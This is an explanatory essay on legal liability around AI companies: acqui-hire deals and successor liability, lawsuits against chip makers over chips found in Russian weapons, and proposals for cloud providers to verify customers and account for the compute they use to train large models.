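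The Justice Department has been investigating the Groq deal since shortly after Nvidia announced it in December 2025. Stanciuc reports that the department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information and could seek fines, but is unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal. The case would be difficult because antitrust law generally depends on a change of control, and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control. Nvidia says the deal shows the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers, which may be true but doesn't address whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid review.

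Nvidia has also proposed to buy a company outright, offering $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. If Nvidia bought all of Hugging Face's shares, Hugging Face would still own its technology, employ its staff and owe its debts, so a person with a claim against it could collect from a working company. In a licence-and-hire deal, the debts stay with the original company, while the staff who were earning the money to pay them move to the company that hires them.

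### The ladder company that changed hands

American courts have long dealt with a similar problem, in which one company buys another's factory without taking on its debts. In exceptional cases, a company that takes over a business is liable for the previous owner's wrongs, which is called successor liability. The leading California case is the state Supreme Court's *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977).

In March 1969 Herbert Ray fell from a ladder at the University of California, Los Angeles. The Alad Corporation had made the ladder, but in July 1968 it had sold its factory, stock, designs, name and goodwill for more than $207,000 in cash, then dissolved and distributed its remaining assets to its shareholders. The buyer set up a new Alad Corporation, which kept making the same ladders with the same workers and did not tell customers about the change. Ray sued the new company.

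The usual rule is that a company buying another's main assets does not take on its debts. The court listed four exceptions:

1. The buyer agreed, expressly or by implication, to take on the debts.
2. The purchase amounted to a merger of the two companies.
3. The buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller.
4. The seller transferred the assets fraudulently, to escape its debts.

None of them applied. The new company had paid a fair price in cash, and nobody suggested fraud. Keeping the same factory, workers and products did not make it a mere continuation of the seller, because California courts also required proof either that the price was inadequate and left nothing for creditors, or that the two companies shared officers, directors or shareholders.

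The court nevertheless allowed Ray's claim by creating a fifth exception, for a company that buys a manufacturing business and continues its product line. It gave three reasons. The sale and dissolution had virtually destroyed Ray's remedy against the old company. The new company knew enough about the ladders to estimate the risk, and could spread the cost among its customers. The new company was also profiting from the old one's reputation, so it was fair to make it responsible for the old one's defective products.

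### The same exceptions when no assets are sold

A victim of a start-up's chatbot would have trouble even reaching the exceptions. The rule applies to a company that buys another's assets, but in a licence-and-hire deal the start-up still owns its technology, and employees are not property. The large company would argue that it had bought nothing that could carry the start-up's liabilities. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) describes a related uncertainty about whether merger law should treat these deals as reportable. If the FTC decided that they were purchases of assets, victims would cite the decision, but a judge in an injury case would not have to follow it.

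Even if a judge looked past the form of the deal, an agreement to take on the startup's debts is unlikely, because the large company's lawyers would probably not offer one. The waiver in the Inflection deal protected Microsoft only from claims by Inflection and its shareholders over the hiring. Users of Pi, Inflection's chatbot, did not sign the waiver and lost no rights under it.

Under *Ray*, the merger exception depends on what happened to the price, so the CMA's finding that Microsoft had acquired part of Inflection's business is not enough by itself. Courts had applied the exception when the buyer paid nothing that creditors could claim, or paid in its own shares, which the seller promptly handed to its shareholders before closing down. If a start-up receives $620 million in cash, its creditors can claim that money. The argument for the exception would be stronger if most of the money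 bypassed the start-up, for example as bonuses to the departing founders.

Mere continuation is even harder to prove. Microsoft, founded in 1975, is not a continuation of a two-year-old start-up. An executive who moves from the start-up to Microsoft creates some overlap, but California courts do not rely on overlap when the companies are separate and the start-up can still pay.

To use the fraud exception, the victim needs evidence that the parties wanted to escape the start-up's debts. Evidence that they wanted to avoid merger review does not prove this. The victim would have a much better case if the negotiators had discussed a wave of injury claims and chosen a licence because of them.

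The product-line exception, which was created for people in Ray's position, fits some of these deals better than others. Microsoft put Inflection's team to work on its own chatbot, Copilot, and did not take over Pi or its name, so it was not continuing Inflection's product. A company that relaunched the start-up's chatbot under the old name would be much more exposed to liability. The exception is also harder to apply when the start-up survives, because the victim can still sue it. That reason is less convincing if the deal has left the start-up with almost no money, but California appeals courts have refused to apply the exception where a bankruptcy, rather than the purchase itself, destroyed the victim's remedy.

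The exception also covers only strict liability for defective products. In *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc* (Sills, 1999), the court refused to extend it to negligence. The owner of an apartment complex damaged by a landslide had sued a company that had bought an engineering firm's assets. It is still uncertain whether software is a product, so people harmed by a chatbot may have only a negligence claim. Outside California, many states do not recognise the exception.

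### A payout and a judgment

A hypothetical start-up receives $1 billion from a company that licenses its technology and hires its staff. The start-up pays $950 million to its shareholders and keeps $50 million. Two years later, people injured by a chatbot it released before the deal win a $200 million judgment.

If the start-up still has the whole $50 million, and has no insurance and no other creditors, the victims collect 25 cents for each dollar they are owed, leaving them $150 million short. They would probably get less, because the start-up would have spent some of the money on salaries and on fighting the case. If only $20 million were left, they would collect ten cents on the dollar.

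Limited liability protects the shareholders from the judgment, but not necessarily from having to return the payout. Nearly every state has a fraudulent transfer statute that lets creditors recover money a debtor gave away at their expense. Despite the name, creditors do not always have to prove fraud.

Claimants can prove that the start-up made the payout to keep money from them if they have the evidence. An email urging the directors to get the money out before the lawsuits arrive would help. Otherwise, they can argue that the start-up got nothing of comparable value in return, which is generally true of a dividend, and could not afford the payout. The payout must have left the start-up insolvent, with unreasonably little for the business it was running, or facing debts that it should have known it could not pay.

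Much depends on when the injuries happened. Anyone injured before the payout was already a creditor, even if they had not yet sued. A court would then decide whether the start-up was solvent after counting those claims, usually discounted for the chance that they would fail. A 40% chance of losing $200 million counts as a debt of $80 million, which is more than the $50 million the start-up kept. Ignoring any value in the technology it still owns, the start-up would be insolvent if the chance of losing were above 25%, and the shareholders could then have to return $150 million, or about 16% of what they received.

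People injured after the payout cannot challenge it on the ground of insolvency alone. They would need to prove bad intent, that the start-up kept too little money for its business, or that it should have foreseen debts it could not pay. Fifty million dollars might be ample for a company with a dozen business customers but too little for one whose chatbot talks to millions of teenagers and has already attracted complaints. If nobody had reason to expect injuries, the payout would probably stand. The court in *Ray* called the old ladder company's payout "perfectly proper" because the company did not have to set money aside for claims that did not yet exist.

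A chatbot that runs on the start-up's servers can injure new people only while somebody keeps it running, unlike an old ladder, which can injure people long after its manufacturer has dissolved. A start-up that keeps operating the chatbot after paying out nearly all its money therefore has less excuse for being surprised by later claims.

Victims also have to act quickly, because the usual time limit for challenging a transfer is about four years and an injury case can easily take longer to reach a final judgment.

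The victims would claim from the shareholders, because the large company paid $1 billion for the licence. But the large company may also be a shareholder, having invested in the start-up earlier. If it owned 10%, it received $95 million of the payout. The victims could try to recover up to that amount from it without proving successor liability or piercing the corporate veil. They might well start with it, because one rich company is easier to collect from than a hundred small investors.

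### Speed, money and the product left behind

There are good reasons to allow these deals. A start-up that is running out of money can place its staff within weeks instead of waiting for a merger review, during which its technology may go out of date. Investors who expect their money back are more willing to fund the next risky company. Inflection's former team could keep building consumer AI with Microsoft's resources, and the CMA's findings suggest that consumers lost little when Inflection stopped competing.

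That defence is weaker if the large company hires people mainly to keep them from its rivals, as Meador fears. It is also weaker for Groq, which was worth billions and may no longer be able to compete as it did before.

A deal could provide all these benefits and still leave the start-up able to pay its victims. In the invented example, the start-up could have kept $200 million and still paid its shareholders $800 million, or bought insurance against claims over its old products. The large company could make either a condition of the deal, but it has little reason to, because it would be raising its own costs to protect people to whom it probably owes nothing.

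A start-up may also lose the people who know how to make its product safe. Inflection kept Pi, a chatbot designed to be a confidante, while almost everyone who had built it went to Microsoft. Microsoft's agreement to lend some of them back suggests that both companies expected Inflection to have trouble without them. But the agreement covered engineering and technical support in general, so it does not show that Pi lost its safety staff or became more dangerous. Showing that would require comparing who tested Pi and handled complaints, and how often it gave harmful replies, before and after the deal.

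After the deal, Inflection could still alter Pi or switch it off, but most of the people who understood it well enough to fix it worked for Microsoft, which had no obvious duty to Pi's users once the transition period ended. A transition agreement could address this at little expense if it named the people who would investigate safety complaints about the old product and remained in force for as long as the start-up offered it.

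## Chip makers sued over weapons built with their chips

A company that sells chips by the million may not know who ends up using them. In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians sued three American chip makers and a distributor over chips in Russian missiles and drones. A federal judge dismissed the case in July 2026 for lack of a causal link. The case is not about AI, but anyone who sued the maker of an AI chip over a customer's conduct would face the same problems.

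### Five attacks and four companies

The plaintiffs filed five lawsuits in a Dallas state court on 10 December 2025, against Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the component distributor Mouser Electronics. Reform Austin, a Texas news site, counted about 20 plaintiffs, including relatives of 14 people who died. Each suit sought more than $1 million. Techzine's *Intel and AMD sued for chips in Russian missiles* reports that the suits cover five attacks between 2023 and 2025, one by Iranian drones and the others by Russian cruise and ballistic missiles. One hit a large children's hospital.

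The plaintiffs allege that third parties resold the chips to Russia and Iran, and that the companies did too little to stop them. They do not accuse the companies of supplying Russia directly (Euronews, 2025). They argue that Texas law required the companies to take reasonable care in screening distributors and not to "entrust their dangerous instrumentalities to a known violent actor", as quoted in *Lawsuits*, a report for the legal news site The Texas Lawbook (Curriden, 2025).

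The warnings they describe came from government agencies, public advisories, news reports and investigators who had taken captured weapons apart. *Ukrainians sue US chip firms for powering Russian drones, missiles* (Belanger, 2025) also reports shareholder pressure to track where chips ended up and criticism of a checkbox used to screen online orders. According to B4Ukraine's *Lawsuit filed on behalf of Ukrainians killed and injured*, the plaintiffs make a more specific allegation against Mouser, which they say helped move chips to shell companies run by Russian proxies.

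In February 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyer Mikal Watts claimed that the federal government had told Texas Instruments, Intel and AMD that their practices for these products broke export law, but he would not describe the evidence (Curriden (2026), in *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*). If such a warning exists, it is far stronger evidence than the news reports. A chip maker can learn from a photograph of its chip in a wrecked drone that some chips are getting through, but not which sale to stop.

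Intel replied that it had suspended all shipments to Russia and Belarus when the war began, and that it holds its distributors to the same export rules it follows. Kohanets's *Major US Chipmakers Face Dallas Lawsuit for Allegedly Powering Russian Missile Attacks* collects similar statements that AMD and Texas Instruments had made earlier. Texas Instruments had also told Congress that any such shipments were "illicit and unauthorized". These statements may all be true and still not answer the plaintiffs' complaint, which is about chips that reached Russia through third parties.

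### What the judge decided

Within hours, the companies moved the suits to federal court, where they became a single case before Judge Sidney Fitzwater. The companies asked him to dismiss it, arguing that federal export law preempts the claims, meaning that it overrides state law on the subject, and that the plaintiffs had not shown causation and had missed the two-year deadline for suing (Curriden, 2026, *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed*).

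The plaintiffs answered that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 expressly leaves other legal remedies in place. They also argued that they had sued in time, because the companies had concealed their conduct until September 2024 and because Texas law pauses the filing deadline during war.

At the hearing in May, Robert Julian, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said that the companies had failed to take ordinary care. Fitzwater asked how anyone would know what ordinary care was. "Expert testimony and common sense," Julian replied, according to Curriden (2026), in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*. That answer gives little guidance to an industry that sells through thousands of resellers. Julian had already given a better one, which was that the export rules require sellers to know their customers and look for red flags. A jury could at least compare a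 company's conduct with those requirements.

On 1 July 2026, Fitzwater held that federal law did not preempt the claims, but he dismissed them because the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies' conduct was the "cause in fact" of their injuries (Curriden (2026), in *Judge*). No later ruling in the case was known as of early December.

The companies won, but the court rejected their argument that export law preempted the claims, and that matters more to other chip makers than the win. If the argument had succeeded, people hurt by weapons containing diverted chips could hardly have used state tort law, whatever their evidence. That spring, the US Supreme Court had similarly decided in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* that federal law did not block negligence claims against a military contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan (Alexander, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Preemption*).

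### From the warehouse to the missile

To prove cause in fact, the plaintiffs must show that a company's carelessness was a substantial factor in the injury, and that the injury would not have happened without it. They must prove all four links between a chip maker's warehouse and a bombed hospital.

The first link is resale, in which a distributor sells the chip to a buyer who may sell it again. The plaintiffs need to identify a sale that a careful company would have refused, because even a careful one can be fooled by a convincing shell company.

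The next step is diversion, when somebody ships the chip to Russia. The companies pointed out that Russia could legally buy many of these components before the United States tightened its export rules in 2022. A chip that Russia bought in 2019 and stored is not evidence of careless screening in 2023.

The third link is assembly, in which a factory puts that chip into the weapon that later hits the plaintiffs. Watts told reporters that his side knew "what kinds of drones with which kinds of chips" Russia was using. But that describes types of weapon, and the companies objected that nobody had shown which chips were in the particular weapons that hit the plaintiffs. Chips from many manufacturers in many countries have turned up in Russian munitions.

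The plaintiffs can lose even if each link in their case is more likely than not, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose investigators have opened 100 missiles of the type that hit the hospital and found one company's chip in 70 of them, and that 60% of those chips reached Russia through sales that proper screening would have stopped. If the two figures are independent, the chance that the missile that hit the hospital contained a chip from such a sale is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and the plaintiffs need more than 50%. If somebody finds the chip in the rubble, the first figure rises to 100% and the overall chance to 60%, which is enough.

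Date codes can help with the second figure. In November 2026, YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reported that a drone shot down over the Kyiv region contained American chips dated March 2026, which therefore cannot be old stock from before 2022. The date does not show who sold the chips or whether better screening would have caught the sale, but a serial or batch number might help the manufacturer identify the distributor that received them. The companies hold the records needed to trace the chips this way, and a claimant whose case ends at the motion to dismiss does not get to see them.

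In August 2026 Ukrainian civilians sued Ubiquiti, a New York maker of networking equipment, in federal court in Manhattan. They say its long-range wireless bridges were a key part of the communications behind Russia's drone campaign, according to TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine*. Assembly may be less of an obstacle for them than for plaintiffs suing chip makers, because a wireless bridge is a finished product with the maker's name on it, whereas a chip is one of dozens of parts inside something else. They will still have to connect the equipment to the strikes that hurt them. The law firm Littler thinks similar suits may follow, according to its note *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War*.

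### When someone else's crime breaks the chain

The last link is the Russian military's decision to fire the missile. The chip makers argued that Texas law does not require them to protect strangers from other people's crimes, and they called the strikes "foreign military operations they had no role in planning or executing".

A deliberate crime often ends the liability of a person who was careless earlier. Lawyers call such a crime a superseding cause. If a builder leaves a ladder in a front garden and a passer-by uses it to beat somebody, the builder is not liable for the beating.

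The result changes when the risk of that crime is what made the carelessness dangerous. A hotel that leaves its master keys on the front desk can't blame the burglar who takes them, because burglary is the reason to lock up keys. In a 1985 Texas case, a man dragged a ten-year-old girl into a derelict, unlocked apartment and raped her. A city ordinance required owners to keep vacant buildings secure. The Texas Supreme Court held that a jury could find that the managers' neglect was a cause of her injuries, and that the rapist's crime did not necessarily break the chain of causation.

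The comparison with the hotel hurts the chip makers. One purpose of restricting these exports is to keep the parts out of Russian weapons, so a Russian missile attack is a foreseeable result of ignoring the restrictions. The makers need not have foreseen which hospital would be hit. Their better argument is that they had no duty to guard against the attack. Without such a duty, a defendant isn't liable even for a foreseeable crime, and it is a great deal to ask the maker of a general-purpose part to protect strangers on the other side of the world whenever a reseller lies.

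### Giving a dangerous thing to the wrong person

The plaintiffs' word "entrust" refers to negligent entrustment. The classic case is a father who lends his car to a son who drives dangerously. Section 390 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which many states have adopted, makes a supplier liable on three conditions:

1. The supplier provides a chattel (a movable physical object) for another person to use, "directly or through a third person".
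2. The supplier knows or has reason to know that this person is likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way, "because of his youth, inexperience, or otherwise".
3. The use physically harms the user, or somebody else whom the supplier should expect it to endanger.

Entrustment does not require the supplier to have wanted the harm, which makes it attractive to claimants who could not meet the Supreme Court's tests for aiding and abetting.

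The second condition is harder to meet than the "should know" standard of ordinary negligence. *Elements Defined*, a chapter in a legal handbook, explains that a person who "should know" something may have to investigate, but a person with "reason to know" only has to draw the obvious conclusion from facts they already have. A car dealer can be liable for selling to a customer he knows drives badly, but not for failing to ask how a customer drives. The Ukrainian plaintiffs allege that the chip makers "knew or should have known", which is enough for negligence but not for section 390.

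States disagree about whether the rule covers sellers. The official comments to section 390 include them, along with lenders and lessors. *Negligent Commercial Transactions*, a 1988 law review note, records claims under the rule against businesses that sold or leased tar kettles, cranes, railway engines and petrol. In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), Vermont's highest court allowed claims against both a dealer who had sold a car to a young man without a licence and the relative who gave him the money. The claim against the relative should interest investors because they also provide funding.

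A year earlier, the Florida Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *Horne v. Vic Potamkin Chevrolet, Inc* (Justice Shaw, 1988), declining to make a car dealer liable for a customer's bad driving. The Texas Supreme Court went further in *In re Academy* (2021), a case about a rifle used in a mass shooting at a church. It held that nobody can negligently entrust an object by selling it. That seems to rule out the Ukrainians' negligent entrustment claim, but not their claim of ordinary negligence.

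A seller has as much control as a lender at the moment of handing something over, which is when the carelessness occurs. A sale can even be worse than a loan, because the buyer keeps the thing for good. The argument for excluding sellers is that they give up control after the sale, while a lender can ask for a car back after the first accident. Making shops investigate their customers' characters would also be expensive and unpleasant.

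A Missouri case shows why some courts allow entrustment claims against sellers. A mother phoned a gun shop, named her mentally ill daughter, and begged the shop not to sell her a gun. The shop sold the daughter one anyway, and within an hour she had killed her father. In 2016 the state's highest court let the mother's claim go ahead. It is hard to see why the shop should be less liable for selling the gun than for lending it.

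### A chip sold, a chip delivered and a chip rented

Suppose a chip maker sells to a distributor whose customer uses the chips to run a model that helps people make poisons. The words "through a third person" mean that the distributor's involvement is not a complete defence for the maker. But to be liable, the maker must know something about the eventual user, and it probably doesn't even know the user's name. In 2025 an Illinois judge dismissed an entrustment claim against the gun maker Smith & Wesson because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the company was the seller at the wholesale and retail level (Everytown Law's *Negligent Entrustment Exception*). The victims would do better to sue the distributor, if it dealt with the customer and saw the warning signs.

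In the second case, the chip maker sells 10,000 chips directly to a developer. The developer's last model gave several users working instructions for poisons, people died, and the developer dismissed the staff who had warned about it. The chip maker's sales team discussed all this before signing the contract. Because the maker knew its customer's record, a court in Missouri or Vermont might well let the claim continue, but a court in Texas would not.

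The maker would also argue that the record concerns the developer's testing, and that the chips have many harmless uses. Knowing that a customer is careless about one model supports the claim less than knowing that a car buyer can't drive, since the customer's next model may be better. The claim is strongest if the maker ships the chips in monthly batches and people die after the first, because the maker can still decide whether to send the second.

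When a developer rents the maker's chips by the hour in a data centre, the supplier keeps control of them. Section 308 fits this arrangement better than section 390 because it covers letting somebody use a thing that remains under the supplier's control. It applies if the supplier "knows or should know" of the danger, so a compute provider could be liable for failing to ask questions. The provider also could not argue that it had already handed over the chips when the warning arrived.

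The provider's best reply is that it supplies a service and the developer never takes possession of a chip. A judge might accept that if the developer rented a small share of a server and was one of thousands of customers. The argument is less persuasive when one developer has reserved a building full of chips for three years, which looks a lot like leasing a crane. Unusually, liability here follows leverage, because a supplier is easier to sue if it can take back what it supplied.

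### How an AI chip differs from a chip in a missile

An order's price affects how much checking is reasonable. A $500 background check would double the price of an order for 100 five-dollar chips. An advanced AI chip can cost around $30,000, so an order for 10,000 comes to $300 million. The same check would add almost nothing to that price, so a jury would find it hard to excuse a company that skipped it.

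There are also far fewer large buyers, and the maker tends to know them. Its engineers may have spent months helping a developer plan a data centre. But the company that pays for the chips is often a server manufacturer or a cloud company, so a chip maker can work closely with a developer on technical matters without having any record of a sale to it. A claimant would therefore want the engineers' emails as well as the invoices.

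The maker of a five-dollar chip normally has nothing more to do with it after the sale, but AI chips need drivers, libraries and security fixes for years, so a claimant can also cite what the maker did after the sale. If an AI chip maker learns that a customer's model is hurting people and then sends engineers to make the model run faster, it would struggle to argue that it was uninvolved. Routine updates are harder to hold against the maker, because anyone can download many of them and the maker may not be able to withhold them from one customer.

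Tracing the chips is also easier than in the weapons cases, where they have to be recovered from rubble, because the developer's own records should show which chips trained a model and which produced a given answer. The maker could still argue that the developer would have bought a competitor's chips instead, but that argument would be weaker for Nvidia if the developer had built everything on CUDA.

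However, the Ukrainian plaintiffs are suing over allegedly illegal sales to users whose purpose was to kill. Selling AI chips to an American developer is usually legal, and the developer wants to build a useful product. After buying the chips, the developer also decides what to train on, what to test and when to release, and the component-part doctrine generally protects the maker of a non-defective part from liability for the results of such decisions. So even with much more evidence of what an AI chip maker knew, a claimant could struggle to show that it did anything wrong.

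The developer is a more obvious target for claims over what a model produced. In a 2026 class action over sexual images of children, the plaintiffs sued xAI and Stability AI, whose models people had allegedly used to make the images. A lawyer for the plaintiffs accused Stability AI of "stripping out stronger safety restrictions to drive model adoption", according to Lieff Cabraser, a law firm. A company that had only sold the chips could say that it had no part in that decision, but Nvidia could not say this about its own scripts in the case over The Pile.

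## Proposals to make cloud providers identify customers who train large models

Unlike a chip maker, a compute provider can keep checking on a customer for as long as the customer uses its machines. Since 2023, researchers and legislators have proposed making such checks a legal duty, usually called know-your-customer (KYC). The term comes from banking, where it means verifying who a customer is and watching for signs of misuse.

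### The 2023 scheme

In 2023 US cloud companies did not have to verify their customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips. A Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed to close that gap and to give the US government early warning of unusually powerful models. Microsoft had already called for something similar.

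Under the scheme, a compute provider would check any customer whose computing passed a set threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were then among the most capable models. They gave no number, but outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training it cost an estimated $50 million, so any company with the money for such a project could also afford the paperwork. Almost all cloud customers would be far below the threshold and would not notice the scheme.

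For a customer above it, the provider would have four tasks:

1. **Identify the customer.** The provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, address, tax number and directors. It would also identify the beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it.
2. **Verify the answers** against government registers.
3. **Ask what the computing is for,** in general terms, and watch for use that does not fit the answer.
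4. **Keep records, and report high-risk customers** to the government.

The government would define "high-risk". The suggested signs include being on a US sanctions or export blacklist, having strong ties to a country of concern, having unclear sources of funding, and requesting far more computing power than today's leading models need. The last sign doesn't depend on who the customer is, and it would presumably flag every leading developer each time it planned a much bigger model.

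A customer might also cross the threshold gradually. Egan and Heim therefore proposed warnings when a customer reached, for example, 50% and 80% of it. The provider would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks. Egan and Heim expected such cutoffs to be rare, because anyone who wants thousands of chips at once normally has to negotiate with a sales team first.

### What banks learned about knowing their customers

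Most of these duties already apply to American banks, which must identify customers and their beneficial owners, examine risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Those duties have a mixed record.

Regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply across the industry. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers split large sums between several days or accounts. Congress eventually made this practice, called structuring, a crime. By 2022 financial companies in the United States were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year to fight financial crime. The AI scheme should cost far less, because it would cover only a handful of providers and their largest customers.

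Shell companies have been a persistent problem for banks. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would make it harder to hide behind one. The register opened, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. Compute providers now have no such register to check who owns or controls a newly formed Delaware company.

Even with a register, compute providers would also find it harder than banks do to recognize suspicious activity. A bank sees each payment and usually the recipient's name, and a transfer to a known arms dealer is suspicious in itself. A compute provider sees that a customer kept 10,000 chips busy for a month, which could be for almost any purpose.

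### Four jobs for a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), goes well beyond identity checks by proposing four roles for compute providers in regulating the most capable models.

As **securers**, cloud providers would protect data centres and networks to stop anyone from stealing a model or disrupting a service that depends on it. Large providers already do much of this. GovAI thinks their usual defences are good enough against opportunists, if the customer is also careful, but not against hackers working for a government.

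Cloud providers would keep records of who used how much computing and when. After an accident, investigators could use these records to trace the model to its developer. Someone who wanted to sue could also use them, particularly if the developer had kept poor records of its own.

As **verifiers**, cloud providers would check what customers told the government. Suppose a developer has to report any very large training run but says it trained several small models instead. The provider could compare that statement with how the developer used the provider's chips, and refer the case to the regulator if the two did not match.

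As **enforcers**, cloud providers would refuse or withdraw computing power when a customer broke the rules, for example by training a model without a required approval. A provider might make this decision itself, or act on a regulator's order or on information from the police. In the United States this role would need new legislation.

Storing a record has little effect on a customer, but losing its servers could put it out of business. Enforcement therefore needs clear rules on when a provider may act and a way for the customer to appeal. GovAI's outline includes both.

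GovAI also identifies a conflict of interest, particularly for strategic investors. A provider that owns part of a developer profits when the developer moves quickly, so both have a reason to report falsely. Amazon would be checking Anthropic, and Google would be checking itself, since it trains models in its own data centres. GovAI's suggested remedies, such as direct inspections, whistleblower schemes and limits on the partnerships themselves, all require a regulator that can check the provider's work.

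### What the provider can see

GovAI researchers read providers' privacy policies and interviewed six companies between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers already collect most of the information these roles would need, to bill customers and maintain their machines.

| Information | What it can show | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer appears to be | Yes, much of it |
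| Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Roughly what kind of job is running | Yes, but the job would probably run less efficiently |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | How much computing took place | Yes, at a similar cost; only some providers collect it |
| Code, training data and the model itself | What the customer is building | The provider normally cannot look |

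Training a very large model is recognisable because tens of thousands of chips run at a steady rate for weeks, exchanging huge amounts of data with one another and very little with the internet. A chatbot serving the public, by contrast, constantly exchanges data with its users.

Software can learn to tell such patterns apart. In one experiment that GovAI describes, it identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model a job involved. But researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than in a commercial data centre, and nobody was trying to fool the software. Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs that the law covers, with software that is right 95% of the time. The software would catch nine or ten of those runs, but it would also flag about 50 jobs that the law doesn't cover.

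None of these measurements shows what a model is for. A model that designs vaccines and one that designs toxins could use the same chips for the same number of hours. Confidential computing might let a developer prove particular facts about a job, for instance that it included a certain safety test, without revealing anything else. GovAI considers this approach promising but not yet proven in commercial use.

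This limits what KYC could do about the injuries in the lawsuits so far. Megan Garcia's complaint was about how Character.AI's chatbot talked to a 14-year-old. Google could have verified every director of Character Technologies and counted every chip-hour without learning anything about those conversations.

### Counting operations

GovAI uses the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computing a customer has used. The basic formula is short:

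operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice, and it is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

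President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. The number of H100s needed to reach it in 90 days follows in three steps:

1. At 40% utilisation, one chip does about 396 trillion operations a second.
2. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so one chip does about 3.08 × 10^21 operations in that time.
3. Dividing 10^26 by 3.08 × 10^21 gives about 32,500 chips.

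A smaller cluster can reach 10^26 operations by running for longer. Ten thousand H100s would take less than ten months. GovAI estimates that reaching it in 90 days would take about 60,000 chips at 34% utilisation, but this would be right only if each chip's peak were about 630 trillion operations a second. At 989 trillion, the number of chips is closer to 38,000.

A provider's billing records give a reliable upper limit on the number of operations a customer performs, but not a precise count. They show how many chips the customer used and for how long, but the provider may have to guess the utilisation. The customer with 32,500 chips could do 2.5 × 10^26 operations at full utilisation, but at 30% it would do only 7.5 × 10^25 and stay under the threshold.

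An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit numbers. A developer that switched to 8-bit numbers could reach 10^26 operations in the same time with about half as many chips, and its model would not necessarily be better.

A customer's total computing use can be larger than the amount it used to train its largest model, because developers try out designs before the main run. Egan and Heim note that a project may use two to four times as much computing as the final training run. A customer that had used 10^26 operations in total might have used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 to train any one model.

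### Four providers, each below the threshold

Developers can also use structuring with computing, by splitting their training among providers to stay below the threshold. Suppose the developer in the example rents about 8,125 chips from each of four providers. Each provider would count 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold. That is too few to trigger even the proposed warning at 50%, although the four together would supply enough computing to train a model that the law is supposed to cover.

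The developer could also use the four providers one after another, renting 32,500 chips from each for about 22 days and moving the partly trained model to the next. Each provider's total would be the same, but this approach would be easier to detect. GovAI recommends that providers track how fast a customer is computing as well as how much it has done, and each provider would see a pace that would reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the developer used all four at once, its pace at each would be only a quarter of that.

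Using them at once is technically harder, because chips training the same model must constantly exchange results and the links between data centres are slower than those inside one. But it is possible. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several of its own data centres. An ordinary start-up would have little reason to accept the extra trouble, but a company working for a hostile government might.

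GovAI argues that splitting training across providers becomes impractical if the threshold is just above the largest existing models. Each new generation has tended to need about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would have to find more than ten suitable providers, and there may not be that many. This is a good argument as long as the threshold keeps up with the largest models. However, a developer that wants a model only slightly above the threshold could still evade it by splitting the training.

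Cloud providers could detect a training job split among them by comparing their customer lists, but competition law may discourage them from doing so. Egan and Heim wanted the government to publish guidance on what providers could share. They also suggested a form of encryption that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. This would not help if the developer used a different shell company at each provider, so the scheme still depends on identifying the real owners.

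### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do, and a less reliable one over time. If better training methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. About 4,000 H100s could do that in 90 days, and nobody would have to report it.

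The threshold could be lowered as methods improve, and Egan and Heim proposed regular reviews for this reason. They also said a higher threshold might become appropriate if society got better at handling the risks. But each reduction brings in more customers, most of them harmless, and weakens the argument that the scheme would burden only a few rich companies.

Computing used after the initial training poses a different problem. Developers now improve models considerably through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. A law can count this computing toward the threshold, but the provider has to know when two jobs involve the same model. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training at one provider and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning at another, the model passes the threshold, but neither provider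 can tell. Making the attempts also looks much like ordinary use of a finished model, so software that looks for the pattern of a training run may miss it.

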